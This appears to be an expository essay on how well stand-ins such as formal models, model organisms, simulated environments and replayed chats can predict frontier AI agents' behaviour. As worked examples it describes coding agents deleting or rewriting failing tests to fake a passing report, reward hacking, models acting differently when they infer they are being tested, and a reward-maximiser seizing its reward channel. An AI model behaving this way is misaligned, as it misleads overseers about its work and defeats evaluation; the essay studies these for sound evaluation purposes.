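# When models of AI agents can predict the behaviour of frontier systems

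## Models of AI agents and the systems they stand for

A model of an AI agent is something that researchers study to learn about a real AI system because it is simpler or more accessible. It may be a set of equations, a small purpose-built network, an artificial workplace or a replayed conversation. The target system is the real system, present or future, that a claim is about. The term comes from the philosophy of science. The standard examples of models in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* include billiard balls representing a gas and a scale model of a bridge.

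Many public claims about frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, come from such models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, evidence about risks from future AI capabilities relies on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Whether such a result holds for the real system depends on the correspondence, the stated relation between the model's parts or outputs and the target's that lets the result carry over.

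### What a frontier system consists of

A frontier system is built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, or weight. During pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. In post-training, developers refine the result, for instance by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. Developers don't write the network's behaviour down as rules, so nobody can predict it by reading a specification.

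People use a neural network only through other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. The prompt given to the network usually includes standing instructions from the developer as well as the user's words. The network may also have tools, such as a browser or a program that runs code. Scaffolding, another layer of software, lets it plan and act over many steps.

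These surroundings can change results a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model, at its maximum reasoning effort, scores 62.7% in software that carries forward only the model's own notes, and 98.6% in software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. At low effort the two scores are 17.5% and 98.0%. Safety can vary too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several studies in which AI agents complied with harmful requests more often than the same language models did as chatbots. A claim about "GPT-6 Astra" is therefore incomplete if it leaves out the software, because the target is the network together with its prompts, tools and scaffolding.

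### Agents, policies and rewards

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science. There, an agent is anything that receives inputs from its surroundings, called its environment, and produces actions that affect them. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A reward is a number that scores each step. For a language-model agent, the inputs are the conversation and tool outputs, the actions are replies and tool calls, and the policy is what the network and its software compute together.

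A Markov decision process combines these pieces into one mathematical object: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of the next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An optimal policy maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step and r₁ the reward at the second.

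A room is either cold or warm, and each hour a controller turns its heater on or leaves it off. An hour of heating always leaves the room warm. Without heating, a cold room stays cold, and a warm room stays warm with probability 0.8. The reward is 1 for every hour that ends warm, minus c for every hour of heating. In a warm room, heating raises the chance of ending the hour warm by 0.2, from 0.8 to 1. If c lies between 0.2 and 1, the optimal policy is to heat when the room is cold and stop when it is warm, as a thermostat does. If c is below 0.2, it is optimal to heat all the time. The threshold of 0.2 is the same for every discount factor γ.

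In a model of an AI agent, the reward is part of the description of the agent. Developers also call the signal that adjusts a network's weights in post-training "reward", but the trained network does not necessarily maximise that signal.

### Four kinds of stand-in

Stand-ins differ in how much of the target they keep. A formal model keeps only a mathematical description. The heating problem is a formal model, and its threshold of 0.2 follows by algebra. A trained substitute replaces the target with another network. For example, researchers train a small language model to deceive its users so that they can try out lie detectors on it. Such a network is called a "model organism", by analogy with the biologist's fruit fly. An artificial environment keeps the real network but replaces its surroundings, for example with the games of ARC-AGI-3 or an office full of invented e-mails. A replayed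 deployment keeps the real network and real users' words. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that ChatGPT users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and generated the next reply with the model that OpenAI was about to release. This method leaves out the user's reaction to the new reply, and often the state of outside tools. All of these stand-ins except the formal model can be run, so they count as simulated models.

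People accept these substitutes because they often can't study the target system directly. It may not exist yet, or it may have no users because its developer is still deciding whether to release it. The behaviour may also be rare. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in as few as about 3 in 100,000 cases, and a random sample of 1,000 cases would miss behaviour that rare about 97 times out of 100. Other behaviour is too dangerous to test for in the real world. For example, nobody would give an agent the chance to attack a real hospital's network to see whether it would. Outside researchers also rarely see a company's private logs, so Williams and colleagues tried their method on a public collection of chats as well, where the forecasts were weaker but still informative.

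### Leaving things out and assuming what is false

A model can depart from its target in two ways. *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing* (2025) gives the philosopher Martin Thomson-Jones's definitions: abstraction omits a truth, while idealisation asserts a falsehood. Leaving the colour of the walls out of the heating problem is an abstraction. Assuming that an hour of heating always warms the room is an idealisation, because it would not do so on the coldest night of the year. An idealisation is deliberate, unlike a mistake. The modeller knows that the assumption is false and keeps it because the mathematics would otherwise be unmanageable. A Markov decision process idealises an AI agent whenever it lets the agent see the full state, because a real agent sees only its prompt and what its tools return.

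An omission does damage when the missing thing affects the outcome, as the surrounding software affects ARC-AGI-3 scores. The damage from a false assumption is harder to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ronald Laymon's test, which is that real behaviour must get closer to the model's as real conditions get closer to the assumption. A frictionless model of an ice rink passes, because ice has little friction and things slide on it almost as the model predicts. Some models fail because of what physicists call a singular limit, where real systems can approach the assumption without their behaviour approaching that of the ideal case. Even the heating problem has a jump, since heating costs of 0.19 and 0.21 are nearly the same reward but produce quite different policies. The same test applies to a theorem about perfectly optimal agents, which passes only if nearly optimal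 agents behave nearly as it describes.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a good model need not look as much like its target as possible. She uses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which pieces on a checkerboard move whenever too few of their neighbours are of their own kind, and the board ends up segregated. Unlike in a real city, moving is free, every empty square is open to everyone, and there is no institutional racism. The model still supports a true claim about cities if the reader translates the inevitable segregation on the board into a susceptibility to segregation in the city. Sullivan takes the idea of a translation key from James Nguyen, who compares an ordinary photograph with a colour-inverted one. The inverted picture looks less like the sitter, but anyone who knows the rule can learn just as much from it.

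Sullivan then applies this to machine learning. One well-known network classifies melanoma from photographs resized to 299 by 299 pixels, and its internal arithmetic resembles nothing in human skin. Some philosophers conclude that such distortions can stop the network from representing melanoma at all. Sullivan answers that dermatologists can still learn from the network which features may indicate the disease, if there is a key that translates the network's features into features of the skin and independent evidence that the key is right. Without that evidence, the model shows only how something could happen. This condition matters even more when one network stands for another. A small network and a frontier system are both neural networks that produce text, and this resemblance makes it easy to forget that nobody has checked the key.

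Philosophers disagree about how much a stand-in can show beyond what could happen in the system it represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Bartha holds that an analogy can make a hypothesis plausible but cannot confirm it, while Radin Dardashti and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, an experiment on an ultra-cold gas can confirm a claim about black holes.

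Liu (2026), in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, reports a common complaint among AI researchers that what works in a toy model may fail in a real one, or may work there for different reasons. He recommends moving from one to the other by changing one feature at a time. A student of his had seen an odd effect in an image generator and reproduced it with a tiny network on two-dimensional data, but could not tell whether the cause was the same. Liu advised keeping a full-sized network and cutting the data to ten images, so that only the data was simplified. This is good practice, but it requires a real system to compare with, so the last step is always an extrapolation when nobody has built the system yet.

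### Three grades of correspondence

In the weakest grade of correspondence, the model and the system produce the same outputs over a stated range. For example, the model might reproduce a log of the room's temperature and the heater's state over a winter. The claim must include the range because a winter's log is no evidence about August. Matching outputs don't establish that the mechanisms match, since different mechanisms can produce identical outputs. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) call this equifinality in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*.

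A stronger grade is sameness of structure under intervention, which means that when someone changes a part of the target and makes the matching change in the model, both respond alike. If the sensor drives the heater in the model, putting a bag of ice on the real sensor should turn on the real heater. To test how much this adds, Méloux and colleagues assembled ten artificial systems with agreed explanations, made broken versions of those explanations, and checked whether more than thirty measures of validity could tell the two apart. Only measures based on interventions did so reliably, and only when they also disturbed the parts that the explanation treated as irrelevant. The systems were simple, and the researchers mapped each explanation to its mechanism by hand. A frontier network comes with no such mapping, though causal abstraction, the mathematical theory behind the test, defines the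 conditions a correct one would have to satisfy.

The remaining grade is successful prediction of new cases. *Empirical Validation and Verification*, a guide to testing simulation models, distinguishes this from fitting the data used to build the model. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for 20 categories of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before they looked at the measured rates. Their largest miss was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of that error to differences between the replay and the real environment.

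Predictive success does not guarantee the other two grades. A crude baseline forecast that every rate would stay where it was under the previous model. Although this baseline contains no mechanism, the replay was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, however, the replay was more accurate in 8. A model with no mechanism can predict well while conditions are stable, so a good record from a stable period is weak evidence that a model will predict well when conditions change.

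### One description, many devices; one device, many descriptions

People often confuse two problems that can break the link between a model and its target. A thermostat is enough to show the difference.

Many different things can fit the description "keeps the room at 20 degrees": a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a circuit, a digital sensor with a few lines of code, a small neural network, or a person with a thermometer and a switch. This is called multiple realisability. It doesn't affect predictions that follow from the description alone, so a forecaster can predict that the room will be at about 20 degrees tonight without knowing which mechanism is in use. But the description doesn't help predict breakdowns, which differ by mechanism. The strip wears out, the sensor's battery runs down, or the person falls asleep. Similarly, "does not return instructions for making a weapon"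 may be true of one AI system because of its network's training and of another because a separate filter blocks the output. The two systems look alike until somebody removes the filter.

The converse problem is underdetermination, in which the evidence about one device fits several incompatible descriptions. Writers on agency have described the thermostat in many such ways. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes it as a switching rule that turns on the heat below the set point. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) describes it as merely reacting, with no internal means of weighing alternatives. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that an observer can draw the thermostat's boundary in several places and assign it several goals, and that even a broken thermostat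 stuck at 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°".

Two descriptions of a system can both fit everything it has done so far and still give different predictions, so relying on the wrong one can directly lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose one observer describes a thermostat as keeping the room at 20 degrees, and another describes it as keeping its own sensor at 20 degrees. A winter of logs fits both descriptions, and another winter of logs would not help to choose between them. But if someone puts a candle under the sensor, the heater stays off while the room goes cold, as only the second description predicts.

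The heating problem is a numerical example of this. A controller that plans with a heating cost of 0.3, one that plans with a cost of 0.7, and a fixed switch that doesn't plan all behave identically in that room. If the house becomes draughty, so that an unheated warm room stays warm with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8, the cost threshold for constant heating rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Once the controller with the cost of 0.3 has taken account of the draught, it heats all the time, while the other controller and the fixed switch behave as before.

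Abel and colleagues go further, arguing that whether a system is an agent at all depends on choices the observer makes about its boundary, the causes of its actions, its goals, and what counts as adapting. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. A forecaster doesn't need to settle the question of agency. Two descriptions that give the same predictions throughout the context of use, meaning the question at hand and the conditions it covers, work equally well there, whatever they imply about agency. The forecaster should look for descriptions whose predictions differ within that context, such as "behaves well" and "behaves well when the input looks like a test" for a frontier system. A record made up entirely of recognisable tests fits both, and Williams and colleagues note that models do sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently.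 More tests of the same kind would not help to decide between the two descriptions, but a sample of ordinary use could.

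## Stating the claim and the evidence it needs

A stand-in can be good enough for one claim and useless for another, so the first step is to state the claim. For example, according to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), climate scientists gave some recent climate models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other quantities.

### Adequacy for a purpose

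Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that scientific models in general should be judged by whether they are adequate for a stated purpose. Most models contain idealisations, so it makes little sense to test whether a whole model is true.

Parker distinguishes two senses of "adequate". A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way would very likely succeed. Her example of the second sense is a storm-surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center run by a set procedure, in a climate like today's, to predict whether the sea will pass a hazardous level in the next 48 hours. One correct forecast shows only that a model was adequate in that instance. A safety claim about a deployed AI system usually requires the model to be adequate for a type of use, because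 the claim covers many future uses.

On this view, a model has to suit its target, its user, the method, the circumstances and the goal all at once. It can therefore represent the target well and still fail, for instance because its equations are too complex for the user to see the explanation in them. It can also succeed despite large errors if they cancel out. Suppose a replay of programming sessions makes failing tests too common but makes the AI system too reluctant to delete them. The replay could still give the right number of deletions, but it would give the wrong number for a case where programmers repaired the failing tests first.

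In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) objects that the standard can work badly when the people who produce data are separate from the people who use them. Her case comes from microbiome research, but AI benchmarks have the same problem. The builders of a benchmark can't check it against purposes they have never heard of, so whoever bases a claim on the score has to check that the benchmark suits that purpose.

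### Six strengths of claim

A coding agent is a language-model agent that edits and runs software. Programmers usually give it tests, short programs that check whether the code does what it should, and may tell it to work until no test fails. If the agent can't fix the code, it can still get a report with no failures by deleting the failing test. People could make at least six claims about this behaviour.

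| Claim | In the example | What the model must get right | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is possible | The agent can delete a test that it cannot pass | Whatever allowed the behaviour in the model must also exist in the target | Proof that something in the target rules it out |
| It occurs under stated conditions by a stated mechanism | Faced with an impossible test, the agent deletes it because its instructions define success as a report without failures | The conditions and the cause | Deletion stays as common when the instructions change, or never happens under the stated conditions |
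| It will rise or fall | Deletions will become rarer in the next version | The direction of the net effect | The rate rises or stays the same |
| It will occur at a given rate | The agent will delete tests in 0.2% of tasks next month, within a factor of two | How often the conditions arise, and how often the agent then deletes a test | A measured rate clearly outside the margin |
| It will be no worse than a bound | The agent will delete tests in at most 0.1% of tasks | Everything that could push the rate up (overestimates do no harm) | A measured rate clearly above 0.1% |
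| It will not occur | The agent will never delete a test | Every route to a deletion | One deletion |

One real case is enough to establish that a behaviour is possible. A case from a stand-in needs further evidence, because researchers who train a small network to delete tests have shown that such a network can exist, but not that a commercial agent does the same. Failing to find the behaviour is weak evidence that it is impossible. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe how GPT-4 Turbo, an older system, at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws in a security benchmark, but exploited 71% on a single attempt with better scaffolding. They conclude that tests put a lower bound on what a system can do, but not an upper bound.

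Correctly predicting an agent's behaviour is not enough to show why it behaves that way. The coding agent might delete tests because it thinks they are outdated, rather than because of how its instructions define success. To separate the two explanations, developers could tell the agent to stop after an hour whatever the tests show. Deletions should then become rarer if the definition of success was causing them, but continue much as before if the agent thinks the tests are outdated.

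Predicting a rate doesn't always require knowing the mechanism behind it. But Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) point out in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* that a model without a plausible mechanism can usually be trusted only as far as it has been checked against observed outcomes, and a new intervention has no observed outcomes yet.

The rate in the table is the share of tasks that contain a test the agent cannot pass, multiplied by the share of those tests it deletes. If 4% of tasks contain such a test and the agent deletes 5% of those tests, it deletes a test in 0.2% of tasks. A laboratory that gives the agent only tests it cannot pass will measure 5%, which is 25 times too high as a forecast for ordinary use. Both factors also determine whether the rate rises or falls between versions. Suppose the next version can repair more code, so that only 2% of tasks contain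 a test it cannot pass, but it is also better at finding shortcuts and deletes 15% of those tests. The rate rises to 0.3%, whereas a model that included only the improvement in programming would have predicted a fall.

No number of trials can prove that something will never happen. Developers need an argument that it is impossible, for example that the agent can't delete tests because it has no permission to change the test files. Even then, the agent might edit a settings file so that a test no longer runs. The claim that it never deletes tests would still be true, but the programmer would be no better off. A more useful claim would be that every test still runs.

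### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose the agent completes 3,000 trial tasks without deleting a test. If it deletes tests with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that the record leaves open, statisticians commonly look for the p at which a clean record would have a chance of only 5%. For n trials:

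(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. For 3,000 trials it gives 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in 20 such experiments would have produced a clean record, which is what "95% confidence" means here. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%, because that probability would also depend on which rates were plausible before the experiment. At a rate of 0.1%, an agent that carries out a million tasks a month would make deletions in 1,000 of them. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean trials.

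The calculation depends on conditions that the record can't confirm. If the 3,000 trials were 100 tasks repeated 30 times each, and the agent always did the same thing on the same task, there were only 100 independent trials and the limit is about 3%. If the software that looks for deletions misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The trial tasks must also resemble the tasks in the claim, and the agent must behave in the trial as it would in use.

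### Verification, validation and calibration

Engineers distinguish between verification, validation and calibration of a model. Verification is checking that the model does what its maker intended. In a simulated software company built to study the coding agent, this includes checking that the program counting deletions does so correctly. Validation is checking that the model matches its target well enough for the intended use, for instance by comparing simulated deletions with real ones. Calibration is adjusting the model's parameters to fit data, for example by changing the share of impossible tests until the simulation reproduces last month's deletion rate.

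Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that the terms "verification" and "validation" overstate what modellers can show. In ordinary English, verifying something means showing that it is true. They say nobody can do this for a numerical model of an open system, because some of the inputs and influences are always missing or only partly known.

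Their example is an author who says she will stay at home and work on a paper if it rains. It rains, but she has gone out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete, not false. Finding her at home wouldn't prove that it was raining, because she might also work there on a sunny day. Similarly, when a groundwater model fails, the fault may lie in its main idea or in any of its supporting assumptions. When it succeeds, another model might have produced the same result, or two of its errors might have cancelled out.

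They are just as critical of a common procedure in which modellers calibrate on one part of the data and then "verify" on the rest. They write that in practice the second comparison usually goes badly and the modellers adjust the model again, so the second part of the data becomes more calibration data. They also cite a review of five studies that checked old predictions. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, and such failures usually came from a wrong picture of the system or an unexpected change.

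Five is a small sample, and models can still be useful even though the argument rules out certainty. Oreskes and colleagues accept that agreement with many varied observations makes a model more probable. They add in passing that many artificial intelligence models probably can't be verified either. The reasoning fits a deployed coding agent, because its users bring new kinds of work and its developers keep changing its software. A simulation that reproduces last month's deletions after calibration has not yet been shown to predict next month's.

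Rykiel (1996) reports that some writers on ecological models call validation essential and others call it impossible. Much of that conflict goes away if "valid" means good enough for a particular use, but someone then has to set the standard for that use.

### How engineers decide how much evidence is enough

Makers of medical devices often give regulators computer simulations as evidence. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a standard, V&V 40, for judging such simulations. Mezher (2022), in *Computational modeling and simulation*, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had drafted a nine-step procedure based mainly on this standard. In the final version, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), the FDA calls the approach "risk-informed", meaning that a simulation needs more evidence when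 an error in it could do more harm.

Suppose a company's question is whether a new size of hip implant will crack within ten years. The context of use specifies what the simulation contributes to the answer, such as the peak stress in the metal when a patient weighing up to 100 kg climbs stairs. Next, the engineers consider how much the simulation influences the decision. It has a lot of influence if it replaces a physical test, and little if it only helps to choose which implant to test. They also consider the consequence of a wrong decision, which might be a second operation for the patient.

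Influence and consequence together determine how much evidence the engineers require. They might check the computer code, estimate the numerical error and compare the simulation with strain gauges on a real implant. Finally, they assess applicability, which is how relevant that evidence is to the context of use. A perfect match with gauges on a small implant under a steady load may be poor evidence about a large implant in a patient climbing stairs.

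Parker calls a check under different conditions an indirect test. For example, rather than wait for a reactor to leak, scientists might test a model of how the radioactive material would spread by trying it on other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there only weakly supports the model's predictions for the reactor.

Most of the early steps also apply to AI agents because they concern the decision more than the technology. A software company might be deciding whether to let its coding agent change a product without human review. A forecast of how often the agent deletes tests matters a great deal to that decision if there is no other safeguard, and much less if a separate program raises an alarm whenever a test disappears. The consequences also depend on the product, since a missing test may be a nuisance on a hobby website but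 a danger to life in a hospital's infusion pump. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) distinguish a failure mode, which is a way that a system can fail, from a risk, which also includes how likely and how serious the failure is.

The context of use is harder for some companies to state than for others. The software company knows its own products, but the developer of a general-purpose network may not know where its customers will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that a developer without this knowledge cannot anticipate the specific hazards.

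Evidence and applicability are the steps that most lack data. Engineers can use the laws of mechanics to calculate how stress changes as an implant gets larger, but there is no comparable law for how an agent's deletion rate changes with a new prompt, a longer task or a more capable network. Records of real use could partly make up for this, but companies keep most of them private, and few published studies compare a forecast of misbehaviour with the measured rate. The FDA's procedure covers only physics-based or mechanistic models and excludes standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. Using it for AI agents is therefore an analogy, and lacks the experience that supports its use for implants.

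When the evidence is too weak, the company can collect more, rely less on the forecast or make a weaker claim. Parker recommends making a weaker claim when climate models can't reliably predict warming to within a stated margin. Scientists may still be able to use those models to show what could happen. The software company could likewise drop its claim about the rate, say only that deletions are possible, and keep the human reviewer.

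### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to require AI developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety evaluations. Outside experts would review the justifications.

For an existing system, the list includes three assumptions: that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways to cause harm, that a system which fails their test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones, and that they have brought out the system's full abilities. Forecasts about future systems need more assumptions. For example, evaluators often look for a less dangerous ability as an early warning, which works only if that ability appears before the dangerous one, and early enough for someone to act.

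The authors think that developers may be able to justify some of these assumptions when the danger is human misuse, because evaluators can try to outdo the attackers. They see no clear way to do so for AI systems acting on their own, which might find a route that no human had considered. They propose that development of high-risk systems should stop if the justifications are inadequate. This could stop a great deal of work, since they believe that many of the assumptions can't be justified at present. A regulator could ask for the list of assumptions without adopting that rule. For the coding agent, even a short list would be informative: that the trial tasks resemble customers' tasks, that the software detects every deletion, and that the agent doesn't behave differently in a trial.

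### The extrapolator's circle

Justifying the first item on that list requires knowing something about the customers' tasks, and the same difficulty affects every stand-in. Researchers have to know how the target works to tell whether a model is relevant, but if they know that, they seem not to need the model. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle, as Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. One response is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason it shouldn't. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least about the two systems.

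Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers identify the stages of a process in the model, then compare the model with the target only at stages where a difference is likely and would matter. His main example is aflatoxins, mould poisons that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Testing them on people would be unethical, so scientists compared how rats, mice and humans metabolise them. The first phase was similar in all three species, but in the second, mice were extremely good at making the poison harmless, while rats and humans were not. The rat was therefore the better model for humans, and scientists could conclude this without observing the whole path from poison to cancer in people.

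The method can take less work when every causal path runs through one stage, or bottleneck. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* explains that researchers then need to compare only what happens between the bottleneck and the outcome. For example, if a small coding agent and a frontier one can both remove tests only by sending a delete command to the same software, everything after the command is the same. An experiment with the small agent can therefore show whether the final report reveals the missing test, but not how often the frontier agent will send the command.

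To judge whether a small agent's rate of deleting failing tests also applies to a frontier agent, researchers have to look at the stages before the deletion. The agent notices a failing test, tries to repair the code, gives up, and chooses what to do next. The frontier agent is likely to give up at a different rate because it is a better programmer, and to choose differently afterwards because its training was different. Researchers could give it a test that is impossible to pass, in a copy of the software where deletion does no harm. If it tells the user about the problem and leaves the test alone, they shouldn't apply the small agent's deletion rate to it.

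Comparing one path in the model and the target can miss another that exists only in the target. In a trial of the drug TGN1412, six volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that had caused no harm in monkeys, and suffered a violent immune reaction. Monkeys and humans have nearly the same receptor for the drug, but one proposed explanation is that a type of cell that lacks the receptor in monkeys has it in humans. The error can also go the other way. An early cholesterol drug had almost no effect in rats, because their livers compensated for it, and its developer nearly abandoned it. It later worked in dogs and monkeys. The coding agent might have a second path, such as rewriting a test so that it always passes, which a comparison of delete commands would not detect.

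People can also change the process by acting on what they have learned. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year. Most villagers gained at first. But the first crop now had to be harvested quickly, so landowners rented machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours, who earned less as a result. Developers who find out why an agent deletes tests will probably retrain it, and the retrained agent may start rewriting them instead. Researchers would then have to compare the stages again.

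## Judging whether an idealised theory of agents applies

Nobody has built a perfectly rational agent, so researchers can't compare one with a frontier coding agent stage by stage, as they can with a small coding agent. A theory of perfectly rational agents rests on assumptions, and every trained network breaks some of them. Whether the theory still applies depends on how much its conclusions change when the assumptions are only roughly true.

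### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the best-known theory of this kind, AIXI, in 2000. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a formal gold standard for artificial general intelligence. At each step k the agent takes an action a, and its environment returns an observation o and a reward r, until a last step m. AIXI chooses its action by this formula:

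aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that might be generating everything the agent sees, U is a universal computer that runs the program, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. AIXI considers every program that reproduces the record so far and gives each one the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end. The alternating sums and maxima mean that AIXI averages over what the environment might do next and assumes AIXI itself will choose the best action at every later step.

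Suppose only two programs fit the record. In a 10-bit program the left button produces a reward, and in a 13-bit program the right one does. The shorter program has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so AIXI presses the left button, which it gives an 8 in 9 chance of producing a reward. If no reward follows, AIXI discards the shorter program.

AIXI has unlimited computation, and no real program can calculate its choices exactly, however long it runs. It is also separate from its environment, so nothing that happens there can change how it decides. It receives reward as a number through a dedicated channel and plans to maximise the total. A deployed language-model agent usually has no such channel, because its developers used rewards only in training. The known results about how well AIXI acts assume that the true environment is one of those it considers.

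### When the agent is part of the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it is trying to change. Even choosing an action becomes difficult. AIXI can compare the consequences of each of its actions, but an embedded agent's own choice is one more fact about the world, which the agent might be able to work out in advance.

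Suppose an agent knows its own program and can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking $5 would earn it more. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Suppose it proved the statement "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get nothing". It would then take the $5, and the statement would be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that the statement is true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem implies that it can then prove the statement itself. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

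An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it can't store an exact description of it. If the truth isn't among the agent's hypotheses, its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and it may get causes wrong even while its predictions stay nearly as good as those of its best hypothesis. An agent that can improve itself or build a successor has to make sure the more intelligent system keeps the right goals. An embedded agent also consists of parts, and a part it creates to make money may do so at the expense of everything else.

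Demski and Garrabrant argue that these problems are different in kind from the one AIXI solves, so a better approximation to AIXI would not remove them. They are concerned that researchers have the wrong basic concepts, and don't predict that real AI systems will take the $5. The survey is therefore a good reason to distrust conclusions that depend on a clean boundary between agent and world, but it isn't evidence that a trained network will fail in any particular way.

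Results about idealised agents can depend on technical details. In an attempt to put AIXI inside its world, Wyeth and Hutter study a version that predicts its own actions and its observations by the same rules. They test it in a simple environment where the reward copies the last action. For some sequences of actions, the agent's confidence in this rule never converges to certainty. But an adversary has to choose those sequences, and the agent might never produce them. Normalising the agent's probabilities so that they add up to one lets it learn any deterministic environment. Another version, reflective AIXI, avoids the problem but still needs unlimited computation.

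### Does a theory of agents need observation?

Researchers in agent foundations try to understand agents mathematically. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compares his work in the field with the theory of computation. Once mathematicians had a good definition of computation, they didn't need to build computers to prove what computers can and cannot do. Altair believes researchers already have enough experience of agents but lack an understanding of it. He can't experiment on very powerful agents because they don't exist, and he thinks present AI models don't show the phenomenon he wants to explain.

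The comparison depends on having the right definition. Mathematicians had good evidence for their definition of computability because Alan Turing's machines and Alonzo Church's very different lambda calculus compute exactly the same functions. Agent theory has no such agreement yet, and Altair accepts that he is still looking for the right mathematical objects.

In the discussion under *Agent foundations*, one reader objects that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory, that people needed experience to learn where that theory is useful, and that humans and present AI models are both available for tests. Nate Showell says the field has persistently failed to connect ideal models to real systems. Others defend the approach with cases such as Einstein's thought experiments, though critics reply that physicists then tested the resulting theories. Altair answers that he wants testable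 predictions about current and near-future systems, but that after more than three years he has no theory ready to test. Cole Wyeth offers one possible connection between theory and real systems. He had predicted that language models would, without extra training, do reasonably well at predicting data drawn from AIXI's weighting of programs, and he reports that they apparently do, though he calls the evidence very loose.

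Critics also argue that language models violate an assumption common in older agent theory, that an agent's decision process is a compact part that could be detached from its knowledge of the world. In a language model, training produces both together in the same weights, and nobody knows how to extract a short decision rule. This objection matters only for results that depend on the separation, so it doesn't affect theorems that use only the agent's behaviour. AIXI's formula separates the two, so anyone who applies a conclusion from it to a language model has to show that the conclusion holds without that separation.

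Some of the disagreement comes from two uses of theory, which Wyeth distinguishes in *Modeling versus Implementation*. Some researchers want to develop a theory until engineers can build an agent to its specification. Wyeth usually wants a model of agents that other people will build by other methods. For example, he concludes from AIXI that a very intelligent agent that plans to maximise reward would probably seize control of whatever delivers the reward.

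A commenter on that essay describes a scale between the two uses. At one end, engineers prove theorems about the exact code they run. Systems whose code is close to an idealised algorithm come next, followed by systems that were only inspired by the algorithm and rely heavily on rules of thumb. At the far end, the real system has little direct resemblance to the model, so anyone applying the model needs some other reason to expect similar behaviour. Claims that apply AIXI to today's language models belong at this end.

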